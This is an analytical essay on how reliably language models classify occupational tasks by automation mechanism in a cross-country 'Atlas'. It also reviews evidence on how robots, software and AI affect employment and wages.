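Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by testing it first with no help and then with increasing help until it reaches a chosen success rate. Suppose the required rate is 90%, and the agent settles 82 of 100 test refunds correctly alone and 93 when a clerk can approve or reject its actions. It would be rated at level 4. But this test partly measures capability again, because an agent that fails alone by making mistakes could end up at the same level as one that fails alone because its developers told it to wait for approval.

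Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions for evaluating an agent, along with interaction with its environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. A translation agent and a refund agent could have the same profile on all five, because none of them measures what the agent delivers.

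## How consistently can tasks be sorted by mechanism?

If a classification is reliable, two people who independently sort the same tasks will mostly choose the same classes. Garg and colleagues ran a version of this test with two language models instead of people.

### Two models, one set of instructions

All the published labels in the Atlas come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To check them, Garg and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. For this test, both models judged each task in an ordinary workplace, with no country specified. Over roughly 18,000 tasks, the models chose the same mechanism 61.8% of the time, counting "none" as a sixth option. The models agreed on AI materiality for 72.3% of tasks, and on the labour margin for 48.5% of exposed tasks.

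The models gave the same exposure level to only 48.1% of tasks, but were within one level of each other on 95.0%. Mechanisms such as workflows and scores have no order, so two different answers can't be counted as close.

Some of the disagreement is probably about whether any mechanism applies. GPT-5.4 mini rated many of the tasks that Gemini rated level 0 at level 1 or 2. The instructions require a mechanism for every level 2 task, while most level 0 tasks presumably have none. A table comparing the classes the two models assigned to each task would separate this disagreement from disagreement over which mechanism applies, such as workflow or planning.

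In a second test, GPT-5.4 mini read Gemini's short explanation for each of 1,000 task-country pairs, 250 from each exposure level, and inferred the labels from it. It chose the same mechanism as Gemini in 67.7% of all cases, 72.8% of the 500 exposed ones and 62.6% of the other 500. Some explanations nearly state the mechanism. For calculating bills in Saudi Arabia, for example, Gemini described a "deterministic, rule-based process". Others may not mention it, because explanations are limited to 35 words and mainly have to justify the exposure level and the margin. The test measures how well the explanations fit the labels, so a wrong label with a matching explanation would pass.

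Garg and colleagues also reworded the instructions in three ways and had Gemini label 1,000 tasks again with each version. Between 84.3% and 88.7% of the tasks kept their status as exposed or not exposed. These results are for exposure, so they don't show how often rewording changes the mechanism assigned to a task. Gemini also ran at a setting that makes it choose its words partly at random, so some labels might have changed even under the original wording, and running the same instructions twice would show how many.

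### Correcting for chance

Two models that picked labels at random would still agree sometimes. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. With six equally likely categories, two random labels match one time in six, or 16.7%. The 61.8% agreement on mechanisms then gives

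κ = (0.618 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) ≈ 0.54

The two models therefore achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

The six categories aren't equally common, however. If both models choose "none" often, they will both choose it for the same task fairly often by luck. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, allows for this by multiplying the two models' frequencies for each category and adding up the results:

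chance agreement = Σₖ *p*ₖ × *q*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of tasks that the first model puts in category *k*, and *q*ₖ is the second model's share. Suppose both models used the categories as often as the Atlas does overall, from 39.3% of labels for "none" down to 5.1% for inference or scoring. Chance agreement would be about 24%, and kappa would fall to

κ = (0.618 − 0.241) / (1 − 0.241) ≈ 0.50

This figure is only an illustration, because the Atlas's overall shares come from labels that take the country into account, and GPT-5.4 mini may have used the categories in different proportions. If it had used all six equally often, chance agreement would again be one in six, however often Gemini used each category. An exact figure requires both models' category frequencies from the test.

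### From agreement to accuracy

The two models disagreed on 38.2% of tasks. If every task has one correct label, at most one model can be right when they disagree, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 61.8% plus half of 38.2%, or 80.9%.

There is no similar floor, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. One can estimate accuracy only by assuming something about their mistakes. Suppose each model is right with probability *a*, their mistakes are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five categories. They then agree with probability

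*a*² + (1 − *a*)²/5

which equals 61.8% when *a* is about 0.78. On these assumptions, both models would label nearly four tasks in five correctly.

Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of how economists use AI to produce data, that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears because their errors are not independent. Leading models have similar designs, learn from overlapping text, and are trained to prefer similar answers. In tests with known answers, they tend to make mistakes on the same items, and this overlap is greater among more capable models. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini both take every mention of "schedule" as a sign of planning, they will agree on the wrong label for a clerk who only copies a finished schedule into a database.

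Garg and colleagues accept this point and cite the review. They describe their outside comparisons as convergent evidence, meaning that several imperfect measures agree. They have no independently observed set of correct labels to test against.

### Comparisons with outside data

The outside comparisons relate the Atlas's mechanisms to measures that should move with them. These are the closest ones for each mechanism:

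| Mechanism | Outside measure | Coverage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical execution | Webb's robot score, from patents | 762 US occupations | 0.72 |
| Physical execution | Share of manufacturers using industrial robots | 23 European countries | 0.69 |
| Physical execution | Robots per manufacturing worker (logarithm) | 19 countries | 0.48 |
| Information transformation | Share of work-related ChatGPT messages | 164 US work activities | 0.40 |
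| Rule-based workflow | Same | Same | 0.12 |
| Planning and control | Same | Same | 0.11 |
| Inference or scoring | Same | Same | −0.07 |

The ChatGPT figures are rank correlations. Physical execution, which is absent from those rows, has a correlation of −0.27 with ChatGPT use.

Physical execution has the best support. Overall exposure barely tracks Webb's robot score (0.05), so the mechanism clearly adds information. But this is an easy test, because a crude label for jobs that involve handling things might also do well against Webb's score. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) point out in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that the score reflects the robots of past decades, programmed machines that did repetitive work, mostly in factories. The comparison also doesn't test harder boundaries, such as the one between a machine that cleans a pipe and one that inspects it.

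The comparisons with actual robot use are more independent, because they rely on firms' answers and on counts of machines. But they cover few countries, so the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.69, and from about 0.03 to 0.77 for the correlation of 0.48. Neither correlation adjusts for income, and richer countries may have more robots and more exposure for many reasons. A country's total could also be about right even if the model had misclassified many individual tasks.

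The correlation between information transformation and ChatGPT use rises to 0.46 when the data cover July 2024 to June 2026 instead of the last three months. It falls to 0.12 when private messages are included. This drop is reassuring because the measure is built from work tasks.

For inference or scoring, the correlation is close enough to zero to be noise. There was little reason to expect a stronger one, because this work doesn't appear in consumer ChatGPT messages. A bank that scores card payments for fraud, or a factory that inspects kettles with a camera, would normally use a specialised model inside its own systems. Either correct or random labels could easily have produced this result. A fairer test would compare the class with firms' use of fraud scoring or automated inspection.

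Another comparison involving this class uses a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated how exposed American tasks are to language models and the software built on them. The study's occupation scores correlate at 0.78 with the share of tasks that the Atlas marks as exposed through either inference or information transformation, and at 0.22 with overall exposure. Because this test combines the two classes, it can't show whether the Atlas separates them correctly. The study's ratings also come from a language model, so they may share some of Gemini's mistakes.

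The rule-based workflow class and the planning and control class also lack a closely matching outside measure. Their small positive correlations with ChatGPT use provide little evidence, and Webb's software score has a weak correlation with the workflow class in the wrong direction. One of the five classes therefore has strong outside evidence, and a second has moderate evidence.

The Atlas's tests on firms are more impressive, but they concern differences between countries rather than mechanisms. In the World Bank's technology survey, scores that varied by country predicted the sophistication of firms' technology with 12.6% less error than fixed industry scores, and did better in 11 of 12 countries that Garg and colleagues had left out when fitting the model. The country-varying scores use the labour margin, and their advantage came from broad differences between countries. Once Garg and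 colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the scores explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation.

### The choice of rating model

Studies in this field commonly rely on one model to classify tasks. For example, Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, asked GPT-4o two yes-or-no questions about each of 19,200 tasks: whether AI could do it without a person, and whether machines or computers could do it without AI. Another model might have given different answers.

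Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate the same tasks using the same widely used instructions. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a factor of 3.6, and pairs of models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels. In county data, the estimated economic effect of AI exposure went from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant, depending on which model had rated the tasks.

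*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which used different instructions and newer models, found much more stability. Exposure scores from its three models had correlations of about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation ignores differences in level. Suppose one model scores three tasks at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and another scores them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The scores correlate perfectly, even though the second model's are always 0.2 higher. If a task counts as exposed above 0.4, one task is exposed under the first model's scores and two are under the second's. The three models in the paper also differed in level, with one averaging 33.1 and the other two about 29.

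The same may be true of mechanisms. A model that tends to label doubtful cases as workflow would raise the workflow share everywhere, but could still rank occupations in nearly the same order. The Atlas would then be more reliable on which occupations have the most rule-based work than on the exact figure of 15.9% for all tasks. The 61.8% agreement doesn't show whether the rankings would match, because it compares single tasks. Garg and colleagues could check by calculating each occupation's mix of mechanisms separately from each model's labels.

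*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared eight models and found only moderate agreement on the level of exposure. The largest differences often came from different but defensible interpretations of the instructions. Older models also rated tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors. If the Atlas switches to a newer model in a later edition, some labels will probably change even where the work and the available technology have not.

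Yin and colleagues recommend that studies report results from several models, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. They also call it circular to use a technology to measure its own reach. That objection is weaker for mechanisms than for exposure to AI, since Gemini is not obviously measuring its own reach when it classifies payroll as a workflow. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) proposes carrying the disagreement between models through to the final estimates, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on it. Because both remedies rely on differences between models, neither can detect a mistake that all the models make.

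### An American task list

The Atlas applies O\*NET's American tasks, and their links to occupations, to every country, so even perfect agreement on a task's label would not show that people in a given country do that task. Garg and colleagues list this use of American data as one of their measure's two main limitations.

The list can include work that hardly exists in a country or omit work that is common there. Suppose a shopkeeper in a small town sells kettles on credit, keeps the debts in a notebook, and decides whom to trust by knowing their families. O\*NET has tasks for matching invoices and for assessing a borrower's credit, but the shopkeeper does bookkeeping, lending and selling in one conversation. A model asked about "matching invoices" in that country may reasonably answer that no mechanism applies to the task, but that answer wouldn't show how a machine could do the shopkeeper's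 work.

The problem is likely to be worst where informal work is most common, which includes many of the poorest countries in the Atlas. Comparisons between rich countries are safer. Separate national lists would fit local work better but make countries harder to compare. Garg and colleagues suggest extending the list and checking individual labels against local evidence.

### What a human-coded benchmark would need

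The most direct remedy is a sample of tasks that people have classified carefully. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers need such a sample to assess the errors in a model's labels. Researchers can also use the sample to correct for those errors.

Suppose experts classify 1,000 task-country pairs chosen at random. Gemini had put 51 of these under inference or scoring, the same 5.1% as in the whole Atlas. The experts agree with 36 of the 51, reject 15 and add 24 that Gemini had put elsewhere, for a total of 60. The correction is the average difference between the experts' labels and the model's:

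corrected share = 5.1% + (60 − 51)/1,000 = 6.0%

The 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. It would be 1.5 if the researchers used only the experts' labels and ignored the other 2.3 million. Dell and Rambachan explain that the method works even if the model is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. A worse model only makes the result less precise.

For a yes-or-no label, they suggest that a couple of hundred high-quality human labels are often enough if the model is reasonably accurate. Six categories need more labels, because a random sample of 1,000 pairs contains only about 51 from the smallest category. Researchers could draw 200 pairs from each of Gemini's six categories, then weight the results by each category's true share. Two people spending five minutes each on every one of the 1,200 pairs would need 200 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements.

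A benchmark for the Atlas would have to include tasks on which models agree, because checking only the tasks on which they disagree would save effort but miss the mistakes they share. *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes an exercise limited to tasks on which models disagreed, in which three language models and four people chose between two competing exposure labels. The paper does not use the results as evidence, partly because many of the competing labels were rounded averages for occupations instead of labels for the task itself. For a sound test of contested labels, it recommends choosing the tasks at random, swapping the order of the two options, and using people with experience of the occupations.

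The experts would need more information than Gemini had, because a short task title often doesn't show what employers are buying. Dell and Rambachan describe a similar problem with satellite images, where somebody has to visit the field because a coarse picture doesn't show which crop is growing. The equivalent here would be to interview employers, or to read contracts and product manuals from the country concerned. To limit the cost, a first benchmark might cover four or five countries at different income levels.

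The experts should work separately, without seeing Gemini's labels or explanations, which could sway them. How often they agree with each other would then be one of the most useful results. If two people who know the work and have the same evidence still disagree about whether a dispatch program is a workflow or a planner, a better model won't help, and the definitions need another rule.

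## Do different mechanisms affect work differently?

An employer automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply, and each mechanism is cheaper for different tasks. Suppose a packer in the kettle factory earns $18 an hour and packs 60 boxes in that time, so each box costs 30 cents to pack, compared with 20 cents for a robot arm. Software would process an invoice for 50 cents, compared with about $2.03 for a clerk. The arm and the software can't do each other's tasks, so physical execution automates packers' tasks and rule-based workflow automates clerks' tasks. If packers and clerks differ in pay, education or sex, the two mechanisms will affect different groups of people.

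The effects may also differ in size. Automation takes work away from people, but it lowers costs, which can raise the demand for labour elsewhere. In this example, the arm saves a third of the cost of packing and the software saves three quarters of the cost of an invoice. For each dollar of wages replaced, the software leaves the firm more than twice as much to spend on lower prices or expansion as the arm does. But the comparison would reverse if the arm were cheaper and the software more expensive. Theory gives a reason to expect that different mechanisms affect different workers, but it doesn't predict which mechanism will hurt workers more.

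### Who is exposed to robots, software and AI

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) compares patents with job descriptions to find out which workers each technology affects. A patent describes what a machine can do, so if many patents resemble a task, inventors are probably trying to automate it. Webb's algorithm extracts verb-noun pairs from patent titles and from the tasks in O\*NET. For example, "Document and maintain records of precision agriculture information", a task of agricultural technicians, produces the pair "maintain, records". A task's score for a given technology depends on how common the task's pairs are in that technology's patents.

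Suppose "lift, box" accounts for 3 of every 1,000 pairs in robot patents, while "greet, customer" never appears. Webb weights each task by O\*NET's ratings of its frequency, importance and relevance. If lifting boxes has 70% of the weight in a job and greeting customers has 30%, the job's score is 0.7 × 0.003, or 0.0021. Webb then converts the scores to percentiles, which show how exposed a job is relative to other jobs.

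Webb calculated separate exposure scores for industrial robots, for software in which a person specified every action in advance, and for AI, meaning machine learning. *How Are Patented AI, Software and Robot Technologies Related to Wage Changes* (Fossen, Samaan and Sorgner, 2022) reports that, on these scores, men with low wages and little education are the most exposed to robots, people in middle-wage occupations to software, and well-paid, highly educated people to AI.

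The newer measure of exposure to robots by Sartor and colleagues does not depend on patents. They compiled a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, from 78 academic, industry and government documents. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity, and Sartor and colleagues averaged 20 ratings for each pair. An ability's score, *R*ₐ, is the sum of its ratings across the 16 capabilities. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the abilities it uses, with a weight *w*ₐ for how much it needs each one:

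exposure = Σₐ *R*ₐ*w*ₐ / Σₐ *w*ₐ

Suppose manual dexterity scores 8 and oral expression scores 2. A packer's job, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 on these abilities, scores (4.8 + 0.2)/0.7, or about 7.1. A teacher's job, with the weights reversed, scores about 2.9.

Among 774 American occupations, pile-driver operators are the most exposed, and sewing machine operators and truck drivers are also near the top. University teachers and telemarketers are at the bottom. Exposure has a rank correlation of −0.42 with wages and −0.71 with required education. Some highly exposed occupations pay well, including airline pilots, who are in the top 20.

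Sartor and colleagues also compared their measure of exposure to robots with an existing index of exposure to AI language models. Across 22 families of jobs, the two rankings are nearly opposite (correlation −0.93). Construction and extraction is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI, while computer and mathematical work is near the opposite extreme. About 18% of workers are in industries with high exposure to robots, compared with 43% for AI.

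Both indices measure how closely technology relates to human abilities. Sartor and colleagues describe theirs as an upper bound because it ignores the limits of current robots and whether they would be worth buying. For AI, they could add evidence of what models actually do from a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which experienced workers judged language models' answers to tasks from their own fields. By this evidence, the models completed about 12% of all tasks in construction and extraction without needing edits, and 52% in computer and mathematical work. The resulting ranking of job families closely matched the AI index (0.91). The percentages are averages over 41 models released from 2023 to 2025, so they understate what current models can do.

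Robots and language models therefore affect nearly opposite groups of workers. But this difference is mainly between physical work and work with information, and it doesn't show whether planning software and scoring software affect different people.

### Employment and wages from 1980 to 2010

Measures of exposure show which workers a technology reaches, but not how it affects them. Webb used American census data to compare changes in employment and wages between more and less exposed occupations in the same industry. The estimates below, as Fossen and colleagues report them, compare an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

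| Technology | Share of industry employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9% to 18% lower | 8% to 14% lower |
| Software | 7% to 11% lower | 2% to 6% lower |

These estimates measure relative changes, so they can't show how many jobs robots or software eliminated. If a car maker employed fewer welders and more technicians, welders' share of its jobs would fall even if its total number of jobs stayed the same.

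Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, repeated the analysis using a different method to match patents to tasks. They used a neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They found the closest patent for each task and counted the task as affected if that match was among the closest tenth across all tasks. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks counted as affected.

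They then estimated an equation of this form:

change from 1980 to 2010 = industry effect + *β* × exposure + effects of other factors + error

Exposure is in percentiles, so moving from the 25th to the 75th changes the result by 50 × *β*. They summarise their results as a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages for robots, and falls of 10% and 7% for software. Multiplying their published coefficients by 50 shows how much these figures depend on the other factors in the equation:

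| Outcome | Exposure alone | With industry, offshoring and education | With starting wages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots: employment | +18.0% | −6.2% (not significant) | −9.4% |
| Robots: wages | −3.8% | −1.8% (weakly significant) | −2.1% |
| Software: employment | −6.3% | −9.8% | −9.8% |
| Software: wages | −7.1% | −3.4% | −3.9% |

The summary's employment figures come from the equations with all the controls, but its wage figures come from the simplest ones. With all the controls, the fall in wages is about 2% for robots and 4% for software, around half of what the summary suggests.

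The result for robots and employment is especially sensitive to the controls used. Occupations exposed to robots gained employment relative to others before the researchers controlled for education, and lost it afterward. Controlling for education is sound, because the American workforce became better educated over these 30 years and a change in the number of less-educated workers could look like an effect of automation. Even so, the change in sign is a reason to have less confidence in the result. Exposure also explains very little of the variation between occupations. In the full equation for robots and wages, adding exposure raises the explained share from 12.5% to 12.6%.

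Septiandri and colleagues say the estimates differ from Webb's because false matches in Webb's method made the declines look too large. For example, Webb's AI score put elevator installers among the most exposed occupations, a mistake that Webb acknowledged. With the newer method, AI patents match only one of the installers' 20 tasks.

This explanation is incomplete. Random false matches usually weaken a statistical relationship, because they mix unaffected occupations with affected ones. They would exaggerate it only if the wrongly matched occupations were declining for other reasons. Also, not all of the new estimates are smaller. The range for software and wages is 4% to 7%, compared with Webb's 2% to 6%.

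Differences in how the scores were calculated probably matter too. Webb used patent titles, measured how common the matching pairs were and gave more weight to important tasks. Septiandri and colleagues added the patents' abstracts, used only the closest patent and weighted all tasks equally. The two methods can rank occupations differently, so the jobs at the 25th and 75th percentiles may not be the same.

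Both analyses link robots and software to lower wages, but the larger effect is from robots in Webb's estimates and from software in the newer ones. The data for these 30 years therefore don't support a firm claim that one technology hurt exposed workers more than the other.

### Did AI follow the pattern of robots and software?

Most advances in AI came too late for Webb to measure their effects. To make a forecast, Webb assumed that exposure to AI would reduce wages in the same way exposure to robots and software had. Since AI is directed at highly skilled tasks, Webb forecast that it would reduce the gap between high earners (90th percentile) and low earners (10th), without affecting the top 1%.

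Fossen and colleagues tested this assumption with American survey data. They followed individual workers from one year to the next and related the change in each person's hourly pay to Webb's three scores for that person's occupation. They put all three scores in the same equation to separate their links to pay, because many occupations are exposed to both AI and software. The controls included education, age, industry, starting wage and how easily the work could move abroad.

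From 2016 to 2021, annual wage growth was 3.26 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to software and 2.46 points lower in those one standard deviation more exposed to robots, but 2.68 points higher in those one standard deviation more exposed to AI. For a worker on $20 an hour who would otherwise have had a 4% rise, to $20.80, the software figure corresponds to a rise of 0.74%, to about $20.15.

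The differences between sectors were also plausible. In manufacturing, wage growth was 6.0 points lower for each standard deviation of exposure to robots, while in services, exposure to robots had no clear relationship with wages. Exposure to software and AI had clear relationships with wages only in services. For people who changed occupation, the relationships mostly disappeared or reversed.

These results contradict Webb's assumption, at least for that period, but they don't prove that AI raised wages. Without the controls, the signs all reversed, and AI was weakly related to lower wage growth and the other two to higher growth. Fossen and colleagues say they can't establish causation or how much firms had used the patented AI.

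Another measure of AI also gives the opposite result. Fossen and Sorgner had earlier found slower wage growth in occupations that scored highly on Brynjolfsson and colleagues' "suitability for machine learning". Fossen and colleagues can't say why the two measures disagree, but suggest that some kinds of AI may raise wages while others lower them, and call for separate measures of each. This is an argument against treating AI as one technology, although they propose dividing it by subfield rather than by mechanism.

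Webb's forecast that AI would be directed at highly skilled work has held up well, since the 2026 tests of language models support it. The forecast about wages assumed that AI would behave like robots and software, and the first wage data didn't support that.

### Local labour markets in Europe

Another way to look for effects is to compare places. Webb's scores come from American job descriptions, but *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) applies them to German register data. Gathmann and Grimm argue in *Advances in Digital Technologies in Europe and their Local Labor Market Effects* (2023) that such scores don't transfer easily to Europe and can't show how technology changes over time. They built their own measures from patents at the European Patent Office between 1990 and 2018. They used patent codes and keywords to identify 14,235 documents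 about robots and 10,311 about AI, then linked these to the industries most likely to use the inventions.

They then used a "shift-share" design. The shift is the growth of a technology in each industry, and the share is the fraction of a town's jobs in that industry at the start. Suppose robot technology grows by 10 units in car making and 1 in retail. A town with 30% of its jobs in car making and 70% in retail has an exposure of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7. A town with 5% in car making and 95% in retail has an exposure of 1.45. If employment falls more in the first town, they attribute the difference to robots. This can be wrong if towns with car factories were already losing jobs for another reason, such as competition from imports.

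In Germany, local employment fell as the use of robots and AI grew, but overall wages did not change. Robots mostly replaced low-skilled workers, both inside and outside manufacturing. AI reduced employment in manufacturing, where medium-skilled workers lost out, and increased it in services.

Gathmann and Grimm find that the effect of AI differs from that of robots and varies by sector. Perhaps AI does different things in each sector, such as inspecting parts in a factory and drafting text in an office. In that case, a classification by mechanism would help explain the variation. But it may instead arise because demand grows faster in services, and a single measure of AI can't distinguish these explanations.

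Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, divide technology much more finely. They sorted 190,714 groups of related patents into 40 technologies by the similarity of their titles. They then estimated effects on employment in 320 regions of 32 European countries from 2012 to 2019, also using a shift-share design. To reduce the risk that local conditions in Europe had influenced the inventions, they recalculated each industry's exposure without European patents.

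Regions more exposed to the 40 technologies combined gained jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the share of people in work by 0.96 percentage points, or about 9,600 jobs in a population of one million. High-skilled employment rose by 4.7% and low-skilled employment by 4.5%, though the low-skilled estimate is only weakly significant. Middle-skilled employment fell by 1.3%.

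Prytkova and colleagues then estimated the effect of each technology while controlling for the others, because firms often adopt several together. They call a technology labour-saving if it reduced total employment and labour-augmenting if it increased it:

| | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Industrial robots, machine learning, mobile payments, electronic messaging | 3D printing, remote monitoring, e-learning |
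| Low- and middle-skilled jobs | Fewer | Generally more |
| High-skilled jobs | More | Generally fewer |

This is good evidence that technologies differ in their effects, but it doesn't fit the five mechanisms well. An industrial robot and a 3D printer both deliver a physical object or a change in one, so the Atlas would put both under physical execution. Yet robots are in the labour-saving group and 3D printing is in the other. Prytkova and colleagues suggest that 3D printing can automate design and prototyping, which used to need specialised engineers. If so, the effect depends on whose work the machine takes over, and machines with the same mechanism can take over the work of very different kinds of workers.

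Researchers could instead classify technologies by their effects on labour. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) develops separate measures of labour-saving and labour-augmenting technology. But when the groups are based on estimated employment effects, as in Prytkova and colleagues' work, nobody can classify a new technology until it has affected employment. A mechanism is easier to identify in advance, even if it predicts less.

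### What a review of 127 studies found

*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies, published from 1988 to 2021, for evidence of three effects. If the kettle factory buys a packing robot, it needs fewer packers for the same output (the replacement effect). It may also hire a technician to maintain the robot, and the robot's manufacturer may hire people to build it (the reinstatement effect). If kettles become cheaper, customers have more money to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere (the real income effect).

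More studies supported the two job-creating effects combined than supported replacement. The pattern was broadly similar across five groups of studies, with some differences:

| Group | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Information and communication technology | New jobs offset lost ones but differ from them; high-skilled, non-routine and service work gained |
| Robots | New jobs generally offset lost ones, and probably come from making and maintaining robots |
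| Innovation | New products mostly create jobs; evidence on new production processes is mixed |
| Productivity | Support for job loss and job creation is about equal, but net effects are more often negative |
| Other measures | New jobs offset lost ones, especially outside production work |

Even so, low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers often lost out. The similarity across the groups suggests that technologies differ more in whom they affect than in whether they create or destroy jobs overall.

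Only the first two groups are technologies. The others are ways of measuring technical change, which could involve any machine. A count of studies also ignores the size of the effects. If nine studies each find 100 new jobs and a tenth finds 5,000 lost ones, nine of the ten show job creation despite a combined net loss of 4,100 jobs. Hötte and colleagues avoid concluding that technology has a positive net effect on employment.

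All these studies of employment and wages use data from before language models came into wide use, so they can't show what happens when AI drafts letters or handles refunds in ordinary offices. Low adoption may still limit those effects. Sartor and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues that found only 11% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI.

### How the evidence relates to the five mechanisms

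None of these studies compares the Atlas's five classes. Webb uses three broad technologies, as do Fossen and colleagues, and Gathmann and Grimm use two. Prytkova and colleagues use 40, but sort them by the wording of patents. These studies therefore support the five-class scheme only indirectly.

The evidence is strongest for physical execution. Webb's robot score correlates closely with that class, so the results for robots are probably informative about it. But those results come from industrial robots and may not apply to other physical machines, as 3D printing shows.

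Results for software are much harder to apply. Occupations with high software scores have slightly fewer rule-based tasks than others, so the wage losses linked to software are not evidence about rule-based workflow. AI is spread across all five classes, so an estimate for AI as a whole combines their effects. If scoring systems raised wages and translation systems lowered them, the estimate could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how much firms used each type.

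The studies support separating machines that move things from those that process information. They don't test the boundaries between the four information classes, including the boundary Garg and colleagues consider the most important, between executing a procedure and selecting one.

### Rich and poor countries

Garg and colleagues use the five classes to compare what automation is feasible in different countries, rather than how it affects work. In the poorest group of countries, more than half of the exposed tasks belong to rule-based workflow. That share drops to about 40% in the lower-middle-income group and to a quarter in the richest. Physical execution rises from about 5% in low-income countries to 25% in high-income ones. Planning and control, and inference or scoring, also become more prominent as income rises.

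Costs may be one reason. Low wages make both robot arms and software less attractive, but a firm can often run simple software on computers it already has, while an arm needs a suitable building, reliable power and someone to repair it. Garg and colleagues likewise note that industrial robots tend to be used in capital-intensive production.

These percentages are shares of exposed tasks, not of all tasks. For example, if 10% of tasks in a poor country are exposed and half of those are rule-based, rule-based workflow could reach 5% of all tasks there. If 50% of tasks in a rich country are exposed and a quarter of those are rule-based, it could reach 12.5%. Rule-based workflow may be the leading mechanism in poor countries simply because few other mechanisms are practical there.

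The figures describe feasible exposure, not measured effects on jobs or pay. They are also based on a language model's labels, which are only moderately reliable.

The Atlas's labour margin is a judgement about what automation would do to workers. In every country, more tasks are mainly open to replacement than to assistance, and in most low-income countries the exposed tasks lean heavily towards replacement. In low- and middle-income countries, even the exposed tasks in which AI is material are mostly open to replacement.

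Poorer countries thus have both more rule-based workflow and more replacement among their exposed tasks. These country totals don't show that rule-based workflow replaces people, because both could be higher in poorer countries for separate reasons, even if the replaceable tasks belonged mostly to other classes.

The results for informal work, meaning work outside formal contracts and registration, call for similar caution. Countries with more informal work have fewer exposed tasks, but a larger share of those tasks is open only to replacement. Once Garg and colleagues adjust for income per person, however, countries with more informal work have a *smaller* replacement share. The unadjusted result therefore seems to reflect that countries with a lot of informal work also tend to be poor.

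Differences between men and women fit the idea that different technologies affect different workers. Garg and colleagues combined their scores with employment data by occupation for 88 countries and found that women are more concentrated in occupations whose tasks are open to replacement. Clerical occupations are among the most open to replacement, and they are exposed even in poor countries. The robotics measure of Sartor and colleagues shows the opposite pattern in the United States, where exposure is highest in occupations with few women. Whether men or women appear more at risk from automation can therefore depend on which technologies an estimate includes.
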